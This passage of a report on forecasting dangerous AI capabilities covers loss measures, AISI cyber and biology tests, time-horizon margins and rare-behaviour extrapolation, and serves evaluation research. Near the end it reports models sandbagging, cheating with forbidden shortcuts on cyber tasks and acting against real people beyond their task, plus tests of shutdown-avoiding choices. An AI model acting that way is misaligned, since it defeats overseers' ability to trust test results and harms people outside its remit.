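A more recent result favours general loss. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* found a single curve linking general loss to accuracy on easier tests. It found another such curve linking general loss to the loss on correct answers to trivia, mathematics and programming questions that its models almost always failed. Targeted loss is probably most useful when models were trained on different mixtures of text, or when someone has deliberately added a subject to the training text or removed one from it.

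Ladders are much harder to build for tasks without a fixed list of answers. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* points out that it is unclear which loss to use when success means that a program runs. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that even an accurate forecast of task loss doesn't show whether that loss tracks the performance people care about. There may be many ways to attack the same computer system, and the loss on one recorded attack would be higher for a model that gave more probability to a different method, even if that method worked just as well.

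### The Evo 2 genome model

Developers have already used targeted loss for a safety purpose. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) introduces a model trained on 9 trillion DNA base pairs to predict the next letter of a genetic sequence, much as a language model predicts the next token. According to The Microbiologist, its developers excluded from the training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants.

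They then checked how well the model predicted the genomes of viruses that infect humans. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that the exclusion had weakened both these predictions and the model's performance on related tasks about human viruses. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year* reports that Evo 2 produced only random DNA when users prompted it to generate such viruses.

DNA has four letters, so random guessing gives a perplexity of 4. Testers can use this as a reference point, but they still need control sequences because some genomes are harder to predict than others.

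Evo 2 was a favourable case for measuring loss on chosen text. The excluded subject had a fairly clear boundary, and two other kinds of test agreed with the loss. The developers were also confirming that knowledge was missing, which is easier than warning that an ability is about to appear. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) later found that the exclusion was not robust.

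A low loss would have been harder to interpret. *From prompts to genomes* distinguishes fluency from feasibility because a generated sequence can look natural without meeting all the requirements of a working genome. A sequence can also work while looking quite unlike known ones, so a low probability doesn't prove that a design would fail.

### Fluent prose and the few tokens that matter

Magnusson and colleagues warn against assuming that a model has gained the skills a community values because it predicts that community's writing better. A model can learn the headings, abbreviations and tone that make up much of the text in security reports without learning how to find a flaw. In one model the researchers analysed, 5% of vocabulary entries accounted for about half of the total loss because they were so common.

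Average loss on chosen text can fall more for a model that learns only the text's style than for one that learns the relevant skill. Suppose only five tokens in a 1,000-token report identify the flaw. If one model learns to find the flaw, and its loss on those five tokens falls from 4 nats to 1, its average loss on the report falls by 0.015 nats. If another model learns only the house style, and its loss on each of the other 995 tokens falls by 0.02 nats, its average falls by about 0.020 nats.

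One remedy is to measure loss only on the decisive tokens. Fang and colleagues (2025) developed a measure of this kind, called LongPPL, for long documents. A reference model predicts each token twice, once from all the preceding text and once from only the nearby part. A token counts as key if the full text makes it much easier to predict and the reference model then predicts it well. If K is the set of key tokens, then

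LongPPL = exp( −(1/|K|) Σ log q(token | context) ), summed over the tokens in K

Averages over so few tokens are unreliable. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) excluded texts with fewer than ten key tokens because their results were often unstable and occasionally enormous. The security report above would have been excluded under this rule.

The rule for choosing key tokens also has to suit the task. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared measures for judging different styles of written reasoning. Two versions of LongPPL had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, while ordinary perplexity reached 0.82. LongPPL is designed to find long-range connections, so it gave little benefit on these short passages.

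Experts could mark the decisive tokens for a dangerous skill by hand. Testers could also compare two models, one with the skill and one without, and keep the tokens that only the skilled model predicts well. The comparison requires a model that already has the skill, so it could help later developers but not the first to build such a model.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a network to predict a model's future test scores from its earlier scores and its losses on all the individual tokens, so no one has to choose tokens in advance. This keeps information that an average discards, but the method requires that someone has already been running the test.

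### A low loss on a wrong answer

In its coverage of OpenAI's proposal, PYMNTS notes that Google DeepMind researchers have cautioned that low perplexity does not guarantee accuracy. Their paper, *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proves this for a common class of transformers, using the task of copying a string of 0s and 1s.

Suppose a model can copy one very long string correctly and confidently. In these transformers, changing a single bit of a long enough prompt hardly changes the model's predictions, so if someone flips one bit, the model will still reproduce the original string and get the flipped bit wrong. That one error barely affects the average loss. If the model gives the flipped bit a probability of 0.001 and every other correct bit 0.999, the loss is 0.0079 nats per bit for a string of 1,000 bits and 0.0017 for one of 10,000, even though both copies are wrong.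 One wrong character can also break a program, so a very low loss on code doesn't guarantee that the model can write code that runs.

The researchers also trained a small transformer to tell whether a string contained an odd or even number of 1s. They used strings of up to 16 bits and saved a copy of the model every 100 steps. On new strings of similar length, loss predicted the test score well, with a correlation of −0.94. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive. Copies with a lower loss tended to score worse, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest losses.

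The cause was confidence, which can give a more accurate model a higher loss, as in the earlier example of ten questions. Suppose one model guesses at random on questions with two options and always gives its choice a probability of 0.6. Its loss is 0.71. A second model is right 70% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 0.9, so its loss is 0.76. An alarm triggered by low loss would go off for the guesser first. This is most likely to happen on problems unlike the training text, such as a new kind of cyberattack.

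### Surprise at harmful answers

Targeted loss can also compare how probable a model finds harmful and safe answers. This concerns propensity, not capability. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, define relative harmful surprisal as

RHS = log( mean perplexity of harmful answers / mean perplexity of safe answers )

If a model's mean perplexity is 12 on the harmful answers and 8 on the safe ones, its RHS is 0.41. The safe answers serve as the control, since differences in writing style should affect both groups about equally. A high RHS suggests the model is unlikely to give harmful answers.

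The researchers calculated RHS for 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, as they stood before further training. They also trained the models with reinforcement learning to please simulated users, in settings adapted from Williams and colleagues' experiments. Half of the users wanted approval for a harmful choice or for their political views.

With this training, larger models learned to exploit such users less when playing a therapist, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. They learned to exploit them more when acting as a general adviser (0.81) or answering political questions (0.72).

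This reversal did not show up in RHS. Within a model family, the more capable models nearly always assigned relatively lower probability to harmful answers, including in the settings where they later behaved worse. Across all 11 models, RHS had almost no correlation with size in any setting. It therefore did not predict which models would become misaligned, and Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that no measurement they took beforehand could replace running the training. The models were small and the users were simulated, but a measure that fails under such controlled conditions is unlikely to be reliable in a commercial product.

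### Who could hold the text, and dangers nobody has named

If a reliable test needs millions of characters, the test text for a hazardous subject would itself be dangerous. Publishing it would spread dangerous information, and would also ruin the test because the text would soon end up in training data. A developer could keep the text private, but then outsiders could not judge how well it represented the danger.

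A government institute with secure computers seems better suited to hold the text. It could run each developer's model on a closed system and return only the average loss, which would reveal almost nothing about the text. The developer would have to give the institute access to the model's token probabilities, and both would need to make sure they kept no log of the test.

The institute could also help developers keep the text out of training without showing it to them. Magnusson and colleagues found matching paragraphs with a Bloom filter, which stores a kind of fingerprint of each paragraph instead of its words. A developer could run such a filter over its training data. The filter would still need protection, since anyone who had it could check whether a particular paragraph was probably in the collection. Less hazardous text on neighbouring topics, like WMDP's proxy questions, would avoid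 most of these problems but give weaker evidence.

Measuring loss on chosen text doesn't help with a danger that nobody has thought of. The closest substitute is to track hundreds of subjects and investigate any whose loss falls unusually fast. But if each of Paloma's 546 kinds of text had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 99.6% of new models would set off at least one. Reducing that to 5% would require cutting the chance for each kind of text to about 0.01%, and alarms that strict would miss smaller changes.

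The categories also come from labels people have already attached to text. A new form of manipulation might not fit any of them, and a cyberattack that combines familiar steps might become possible without an unusual fall in loss on any one category. Kangaslahti and colleagues' method, POLCA, doesn't need these labels, but someone would still have to look at a group of tokens and recognise that it was dangerous.

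## How early can direct tests of dangerous capabilities give warning?

A model may predict reports of cyberattacks well without being able to carry one out. Testers can instead measure the ability directly, for example by seeing whether the model can break into a simulated company network. On its own, such a test shows only whether the model already has the ability. To get an early warning, testers also need easier versions of the task and an estimate of how quickly models progress from those to the real one.

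### From a threat to an alert level

Testers start with a threat model, which specifies who might cause harm, by what steps, and what the AI would contribute. Jin and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker with a general scientific education but no specialist training or laboratory. This attacker can question a commercial model repeatedly. A state weapons programme would want different help, so that threat would need a different test.

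Testers then choose proxy tasks, which stand in for steps of the attack but are safer to run. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 leading models since November 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes several types of task, including automatically marked questions (WMDP is a public example), written laboratory protocols, and simulated computer networks called cyber ranges.

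Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do, can change a score more than a new generation of models does. Pimpale and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. The model solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. With the best public scaffold known to use the same model, it solved 62.2%. A tester who used only the simple scaffold would have underestimated the score the model could reach by almost half.

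Testers set an alert level below the level they consider dangerous. The margin between the two has to cover the progress models make before the next test, the time needed to put safeguards in place, and measurement error.

### Setting the margin

For cyberattacks, one can calculate a margin from the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. Task length is the time a human expert takes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a success rate of 80% and puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months.

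If D is the dangerous horizon, t the time to cover, d the doubling time and u an allowance for measurement error, the alert level is

A = D / (u · 2^(t/d))

Suppose a horizon of eight hours would be dangerous, the next test is four months away, and safeguards take another two months to put in place. The margin must then cover six months of progress.

The value of u is harder to choose. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed software tests run by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The table applies the same factor to cyber tasks.

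| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Alert level, no allowance for error | Alert level, u = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.7 times | 4.8 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 4.7 months | 2.4 times | 3.3 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 2.35 months | 5.9 times | 1.4 hours | 36 minutes |

A developer who relied on the 8-month estimate of the doubling time and made no allowance for error would set the alert at 4.8 hours. If the true doubling time were 4.7 months and the developer's best model were just below the alert level, the developer could have a dangerous model three and a half months later, before the next test. The horizon would be 11.5 hours by the time safeguards were ready.

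AISI's estimate of 4.7 months was fairly stable, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. But the next two models AISI reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were both well above the trend, so a margin based only on the scatter of past results would have been too small. AISI could not tell whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

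The formula also assumes that each doubling is equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this on 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A growth rate measured while models were progressing through the 2-to-30-minute range would make the margin too large, which errs on the safe side, but one measured just before that would make it too small.

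Testing each model only once, at release, can also miss capabilities that appear in later versions. AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview and found that it could complete a cyber range that no model had completed before.

### Results in biology and chemistry

AISI's biology and chemistry tests show how results on an easier test can give early warning of results on a harder one. AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biology experts at the start of 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored roughly 61%, about 1.6 times the experts' score.

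Writing a usable laboratory protocol is harder, because one missing step can ruin the experiment. AISI marks protocols out of 10, and a score below 5 means an essential part is missing. It checked the marking by trying some protocols in a laboratory. Models began to write feasible protocols in late 2024, less than a year after they surpassed the experts at answering questions. They also became up to 90% better than experts at advising people whose experiments had gone wrong.

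However, models still struggled to complete a multi-step genetic design task in 2025, even though they could find the separate pieces online. The questions therefore gave some warning about the protocols, but they would have been poor predictors of performance on the design task. Jin and colleagues' results suggest that models' hazardous knowledge has continued to increase in 2026, but better answers to questions don't show whether models can now complete long tasks.

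### Results in cyberattack

In early 2024 the best models completed just over 10% of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks. By 2025 they completed about half, and that year a model completed an expert-level task for the first time. In spring 2026, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%. GPT-5.4 passed 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%.

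Separate tasks don't show whether a model can plan and finish a whole attack, so AISI also built cyber ranges.

| Range | What it simulates | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network | Mythos Preview, 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | An attack on an industrial control system | Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | A company network with stronger security and no planted way in | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 attempts |

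The results for the first two ranges date from spring 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) appeared on 1 December. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

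The tests did give some warning. Mythos Preview's completion of The Last Ones in April was a sign that models would soon manage harder networks, and defenders who acted on it had several months to prepare. But the forecast of how long the harder range would remain unsolved was wrong.

These results also don't show that the models can break into any company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of Windows' security features, and that nobody was defending the network. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. However, a bigger budget, a better scaffold or human guidance could have improved the results, which AISI regards as a minimum.

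### What people can do with a model's help

Most of these tests measure the model working alone, but many threat models involve a person using it. A human-uplift study measures the difference the model makes by comparing people who have it with people who have only ordinary tools.

AISI asked non-experts to write protocols for a virology procedure. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible one, compared with those who had only the internet. The practical effect depends on how often people succeed without AI. If 20% of the internet-only group succeeded, the success rate with AI would be 54%. If only 1% did, it would be about 4.5%.

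This is stronger evidence of danger than a score on a knowledge test, because the participants had to ask useful questions and recognise usable answers. But the study measured written protocols, and a novice might still fail in the laboratory. DIGIT reports AISI's broader finding that AI helps non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously couldn't do. AISI planned to publish more of its research on practical laboratory tasks.

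Uplift can also be much smaller than test scores suggest. METR's preliminary study of software developers in 2025 found no significant gain in productivity from AI, while models were improving quickly on programming tests. Developers have to explain the task, check the result and fit it into a larger project, none of which a typical benchmark requires. A would-be attacker has similar work to do. An expert attacker might gain more from a model than a novice would, because experts can spot its mistakes, or less, because they need less help. AISI's Zero Energy tests cannot settle this because they did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

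Uplift studies are too slow to be the main source of warning. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated for cyber tasks, the best models' horizon will grow about 2.4-fold during a six-month study. The study's result would still help check whether a quick test measures something that matters.

### Forecasting a score before the test

Trends in scores can extend the warning beyond the next test. One method, observational scaling laws, uses the results of existing models, so researchers don't have to train new ones. They look for a few general factors that explain most of the differences in many models' scores across many tests. Ruan and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2024, found that one factor accounted for about 80% of the variation.

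An S-shaped curve, like the one used in a capability index, then converts a model's value on that factor into an expected score on a particular test. Researchers fit the curve to the scores of models already tested. To forecast a future model's score, they also have to predict its value on the factor, for example by assuming that past growth continues.

Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of making such forecasts. Each started from either a model's release date or its training compute, and predicted the score either directly or through one of two general measures. The first measure was PC-1, the main factor from the table. The second was Elo, a rating based on which of two models' replies people prefer.

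They tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks by fitting each method to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The errors below are root-mean-square errors, in percentage points, for the best models at each point in time. This measure gives large misses extra weight.

| Route to the forecast | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the score | 12.5 | 11.9 |
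| Through Elo | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Forecasts with an error of 8 points can show that a skill is improving, but not when it will cross a particular level. The comparison also included few leading models, and some forecasts covered only about two months, so it is weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast the performance of AI agents by predicting Elo from release date and benchmark scores from Elo. They predicted that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified by January 2026, and warned that this might be too low because the method ignored recent gains from longer reasoning. The forecast was probably slightly too high. The best score in a later dataset that runs to March 2026 is about 81%, though developers use different scaffolds.

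For Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, they forecast that scores would reach 66% in January 2026 and 90% in December 2026. Their 95% interval for reaching 90% ran from April 2026 to April 2029, which is too wide for a government to schedule much around.

Forecasts of time horizons have been just as hard to judge. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best model would have a 24-hour horizon on METR's software tasks by the end of the year, at a 50% success rate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that by March the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours and the forecast looked much too low. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. That is close to Cotra's January forecast, but METR had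 added harder tasks, so the figures may not be comparable.

Trends in programming may also be poor predictors of other dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI cautions that the recent acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. Such tasks include much of manipulation and any laboratory work that takes weeks to produce a result.

### How much a general score leaves unexplained

According to Pimpale and colleagues, Owen found in 2024 that training compute predicted average performance across a large set of tasks, but not performance on individual tasks.

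Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, provides a way to estimate how far two skills can differ. The study compares scores on SWE-bench Verified with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, for 34 models from 10 developers. The correlation was 0.72, and the fitted line was

GPQA = 0.513 × SWE-bench + 46.4

A correlation of 0.72 means that coding scores account for about 52% of the variation in science scores. The typical error was 8.2 points, and the 95% prediction interval was 16.2 points either side of the fitted line. For a model that scores 80% on coding, the line predicts 87% on science, with an interval from 71% to 100%.

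Part of the scatter comes from differences between developers. Google's models tended to do better at science than their coding scores predicted, and Anthropic's tended to do worse. Within one developer's models, the correlation was above 0.87, so a developer could forecast its own next model more accurately than an outsider. But when Amin predicted one developer's science scores from everyone else's models, the average error was 9.2 points.

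Amin also compared GPT-5.4 at two settings that differed only in how much computing it used to answer. Its science score rose by 7.8 points relative to the line, though its pretraining loss was the same because both settings used the same model.

Amin interprets these patterns by analogy with phase transitions in physics, but a few dozen scores, mostly reported by the developers themselves, are weak support for that analogy. The size of the scatter doesn't depend on it. Developers try hard to do well on both SWE-bench and GPQA, so a dangerous skill that some developers train and others filter out could vary more than scores on these tests.

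### When the tests run out

A test can't measure how far a model's ability extends unless it includes tasks the model fails. AISI's longest cyber task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Six tasks is a small sample, since a model that could do only 61% of such tasks would still have a 5% chance of completing all six. AISI therefore can't tell how quickly these models' success would decline on longer tasks.

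This problem, called saturation, occurs even though AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The limit keeps results comparable over time, but it also means they understate what a determined attacker could get from the model, so an alert level based on them needs a larger margin. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its cyber ranges and thinks models would do better with even more.

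METR has the same difficulty with software. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the danger level were 40 hours, this result could not show whether the model had reached it. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) warned in April that METR's chart of time horizons might soon be obsolete.

METR responded by adding longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment and colleagues now estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months on tasks with checkable answers. Models do less well on tasks that need judgement, which are also harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one such task, in which models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, which suggests that testers can't yet rely on models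 to replace saturated tests.

Harder tests are also expensive and slow to prepare. Timing two experts on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, which would cost almost $1 million at $300 an hour. Zero Energy took five months to prepare, longer than METR's current doubling time.

Models can also make a test result misleading. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In AISI's experiments up to 2025, some models could sandbag when told to, but AISI had no evidence of a model doing it unprompted. Models can also inflate their scores. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in an AISI study used shortcuts, including forbidden ones, on cybersecurity tasks. A high score might then reflect a flaw in the test, although finding such a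 flaw is also a useful skill for an attacker. Testers therefore have to read the records of what the model did as well as the scores.

Realistic tests carry their own risks. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in which agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened its controls and resumed most of its testing around the start of October. During such a pause, a new model could gain a dangerous ability without an outside test to detect it.

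Direct tests cover only dangers that someone has thought to test for. Jin and colleagues, for example, exclude agents that act on their own over long periods. An open-ended task can partly make up for this. In AISI's Zero Energy range, AISI had not planned a way into the network for the models to find. The models devised and tested attack techniques that AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. But the testers had still chosen to look at cyberattack, and the range would not have revealed an ability to manipulate people.

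### Cost, timing and specificity

Measuring loss is far cheaper than direct testing. Developers already compute loss throughout pretraining, and a new test set needs only suitable text. Running a direct test can also be cheap, and the median Zero Energy run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Most of the expense is in designing tasks, timing human experts and keeping the test secure, and testers have to pay it again whenever the tasks become too easy for new models.

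Loss is also available earlier than direct test results. A developer can forecast it before training begins and measure it before post-training starts. Testers can test a half-finished model directly, but the model may fail at tasks that it would manage after post-training. Loss could therefore give an earlier warning of a danger that developers have already linked to a particular loss. Direct tests that range from easy to hard can make up some of that time, since success on easy tasks in one generation of models warns that the next may manage harder ones.

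Direct tests are much better than average loss at identifying which danger is close. By thezvi's account, GPT-5.5 has about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4.5 (0.876). Yet GPT-5.5 completed the whole simulated attack in The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Pachocki places the new cyber abilities below a loss of 0.80, but an alarm set at that level would not have gone off.

The 0.80 threshold fits Zero Energy better. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy and has a loss of roughly 0.82, so the threshold would have separated it from the two Astra models if their losses are below 0.80. Whether 0.80 is a useful warning level therefore depends on which attack counts as dangerous, and developers can find the loss that corresponds to that attack only by running the direct test.

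## Can rare behaviours be forecast from samples or from a model's internals?

A direct test can miss a rare behaviour. A developer might try a model on a few thousand prompts before release, and users may then send it billions. Average loss does not help, because one prompt in a million has almost no effect on an average.

### What a clean test rules out

If a tester tries 1,000 prompts and sees no failures, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.3%. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^1000, which is 5% when p is about 0.003. In general, n tests without a failure put a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. Over a billion uses, a rate of 0.3% would mean three million failures. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, the tester would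 need about three billion tests without a failure.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that is likely to comply with a forbidden request for one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, but a deployment of ten billion would include about a hundred.

Failures can also be rare among the answers to a single prompt, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five openly available, safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one answer to each, always choosing the most probable next token. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%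 of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These models rarely answered harmfully, but testing one answer per request made harmful answers look much rarer than they were.

Sampling on that scale takes more than three million answers per model. Angell and colleagues developed a statistical method that gives similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method still estimates risk one prompt at a time, so a developer also has to estimate the risk of prompts outside the test.

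### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a refusal hides information. Two prompts may both get a refusal, although the model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering one of them harmfully and a 1 in a billion chance of answering the other. They call this chance the elicitation probability, p, and turn it into a score:

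ψ = −log(−log p)

When p is the probability of a specific answer, −log p is the model's loss on that answer. The method is therefore close to measuring targeted loss, but it uses only the prompts with the lowest losses instead of averaging over all of them.

To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the share of prompts S(ψ) that score above ψ follows a simple rule once ψ is high enough:

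log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. One prompt in n scores above the level where S = 1/n, so that level is

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The slope a is negative, so Q(n) rises with n. Converting the score back into a probability gives exp(−exp(−Q(n))), the forecast for the riskiest of n prompts.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and the riskiest has a probability of 1 in 10,000. On this method, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. Here −log₁₀ p fell from 6 to 4, so the factor is two-thirds. (The actual method would use ten prompts, not two.)

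| Number of prompts | −log₁₀ p for the riskiest prompt | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.35 | 1 in 2.2 |

A test with no harmful answers would thus lead to a forecast that, among a billion prompts, at least one will produce a harmful answer almost half the times it is tried. But the forecast is sensitive to a few prompts. If the riskiest test prompt had a 1 in 30,000 probability of producing a harmful answer instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 1 in 310 instead of 1 in 60.

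Small risks also add up across many prompts. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance of at least one, even though no single prompt is likely to produce one. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk by sampling at random from the extrapolated distribution.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For each of 19 hazardous topics in chemistry and biology, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts. Their extreme-value method used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base models. Its forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or about 250-fold, and underestimated the risk 72%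 of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

The extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of these misses probably involved very small probabilities, since the average error was below 0.02 in absolute terms. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test prompts to about 1.3 with 1,000.

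Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence, which is quick to compute but ignores other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or about 1.5-fold. When every test prompt had an elicitation probability below 50% but a later prompt exceeded 50%, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

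Jones and colleagues also tested whether unusual instructions from a business using the model could lead it to choose an action that increased its own power or prevented a shutdown. Their forecasts of the riskiest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. But the questions were multiple-choice, and a model may act differently when it has real tools.

None of the experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of about a thousand. Going from a thousand prompts to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked that the line stays straight that far.

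*Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Anthropic's summary of the work, describes the broader goal as predicting models' propensity for dangerous behaviour. The method can show that a model which nearly always refuses will eventually comply, but not that a model is about to gain an ability it completely lacks.

### Prompts unlike any in the test

The forecast assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source, but people who want harmful answers will look for new kinds of prompt. Even if the source stays the same, a small test may miss a rare kind of prompt. In one experiment by Schwarzer and Niekum, optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. At that rate, a test of 44 prompts would have an 87% chance of including none, and a deployment of 891 prompts would have a 94% chance of including at least one. No method of fitting a line to results from ordinary prompts can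 show how a model responds to attacks that are missing from the test.

Schwarzer and Niekum show mathematically that random noise in the highest scores usually makes the forecast too high, a bend in the tail of the distribution can push it either way, and leaving out a kind of prompt makes it too low. For real user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. With 44 test prompts, at the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true risk was 5 to 246 times the forecast.

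Another approach is to search for rare failures while tracking how rare they are. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, do this in stages of increasing severity. If one in ten prompts at each stage reaches the next, a behaviour four stages up has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and a tester can estimate each step from a modest number of prompts. They needed as few as 200 prompts to estimate how often models produce extremely long replies, a harmless but costly fault. The result depends on an artificial distribution of prompts, so it is useful for comparing models but doesn't show how often real users will see the fault.

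### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the forecast becomes accurate, which they call forecastability training. They repeatedly split a set of prompts at random into a small test and a large simulated deployment, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce the squared error.

The danger is that a model could become more predictable by becoming worse. In one run without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore blocks any change that would directly raise a prompt's risk score.

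In a game where a small language model must keep a password secret, forecastability training reduced the forecast's squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Training the model to leak less, or correcting the forecast afterwards, reduced it by a factor of less than 6. In a second game, where an agent had to avoid traps on a grid, forecastability training did no better than ordinary training for a higher score (factors of 14 and 15).

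In the first runs on real toxic prompts, the forecast error fell at all four model sizes, by average factors of about 5 to 326, but the models had collapsed. When Schwarzer and Niekum gave some of them ordinary prompts, most replies consisted of asterisks. A penalty meant to preserve normal replies had applied to the token that opens the model's reasoning instead of the first token of the reply. Models trained with the comparison method also collapsed. Schwarzer and Niekum report these failures and do not count the runs as evidence for their method.

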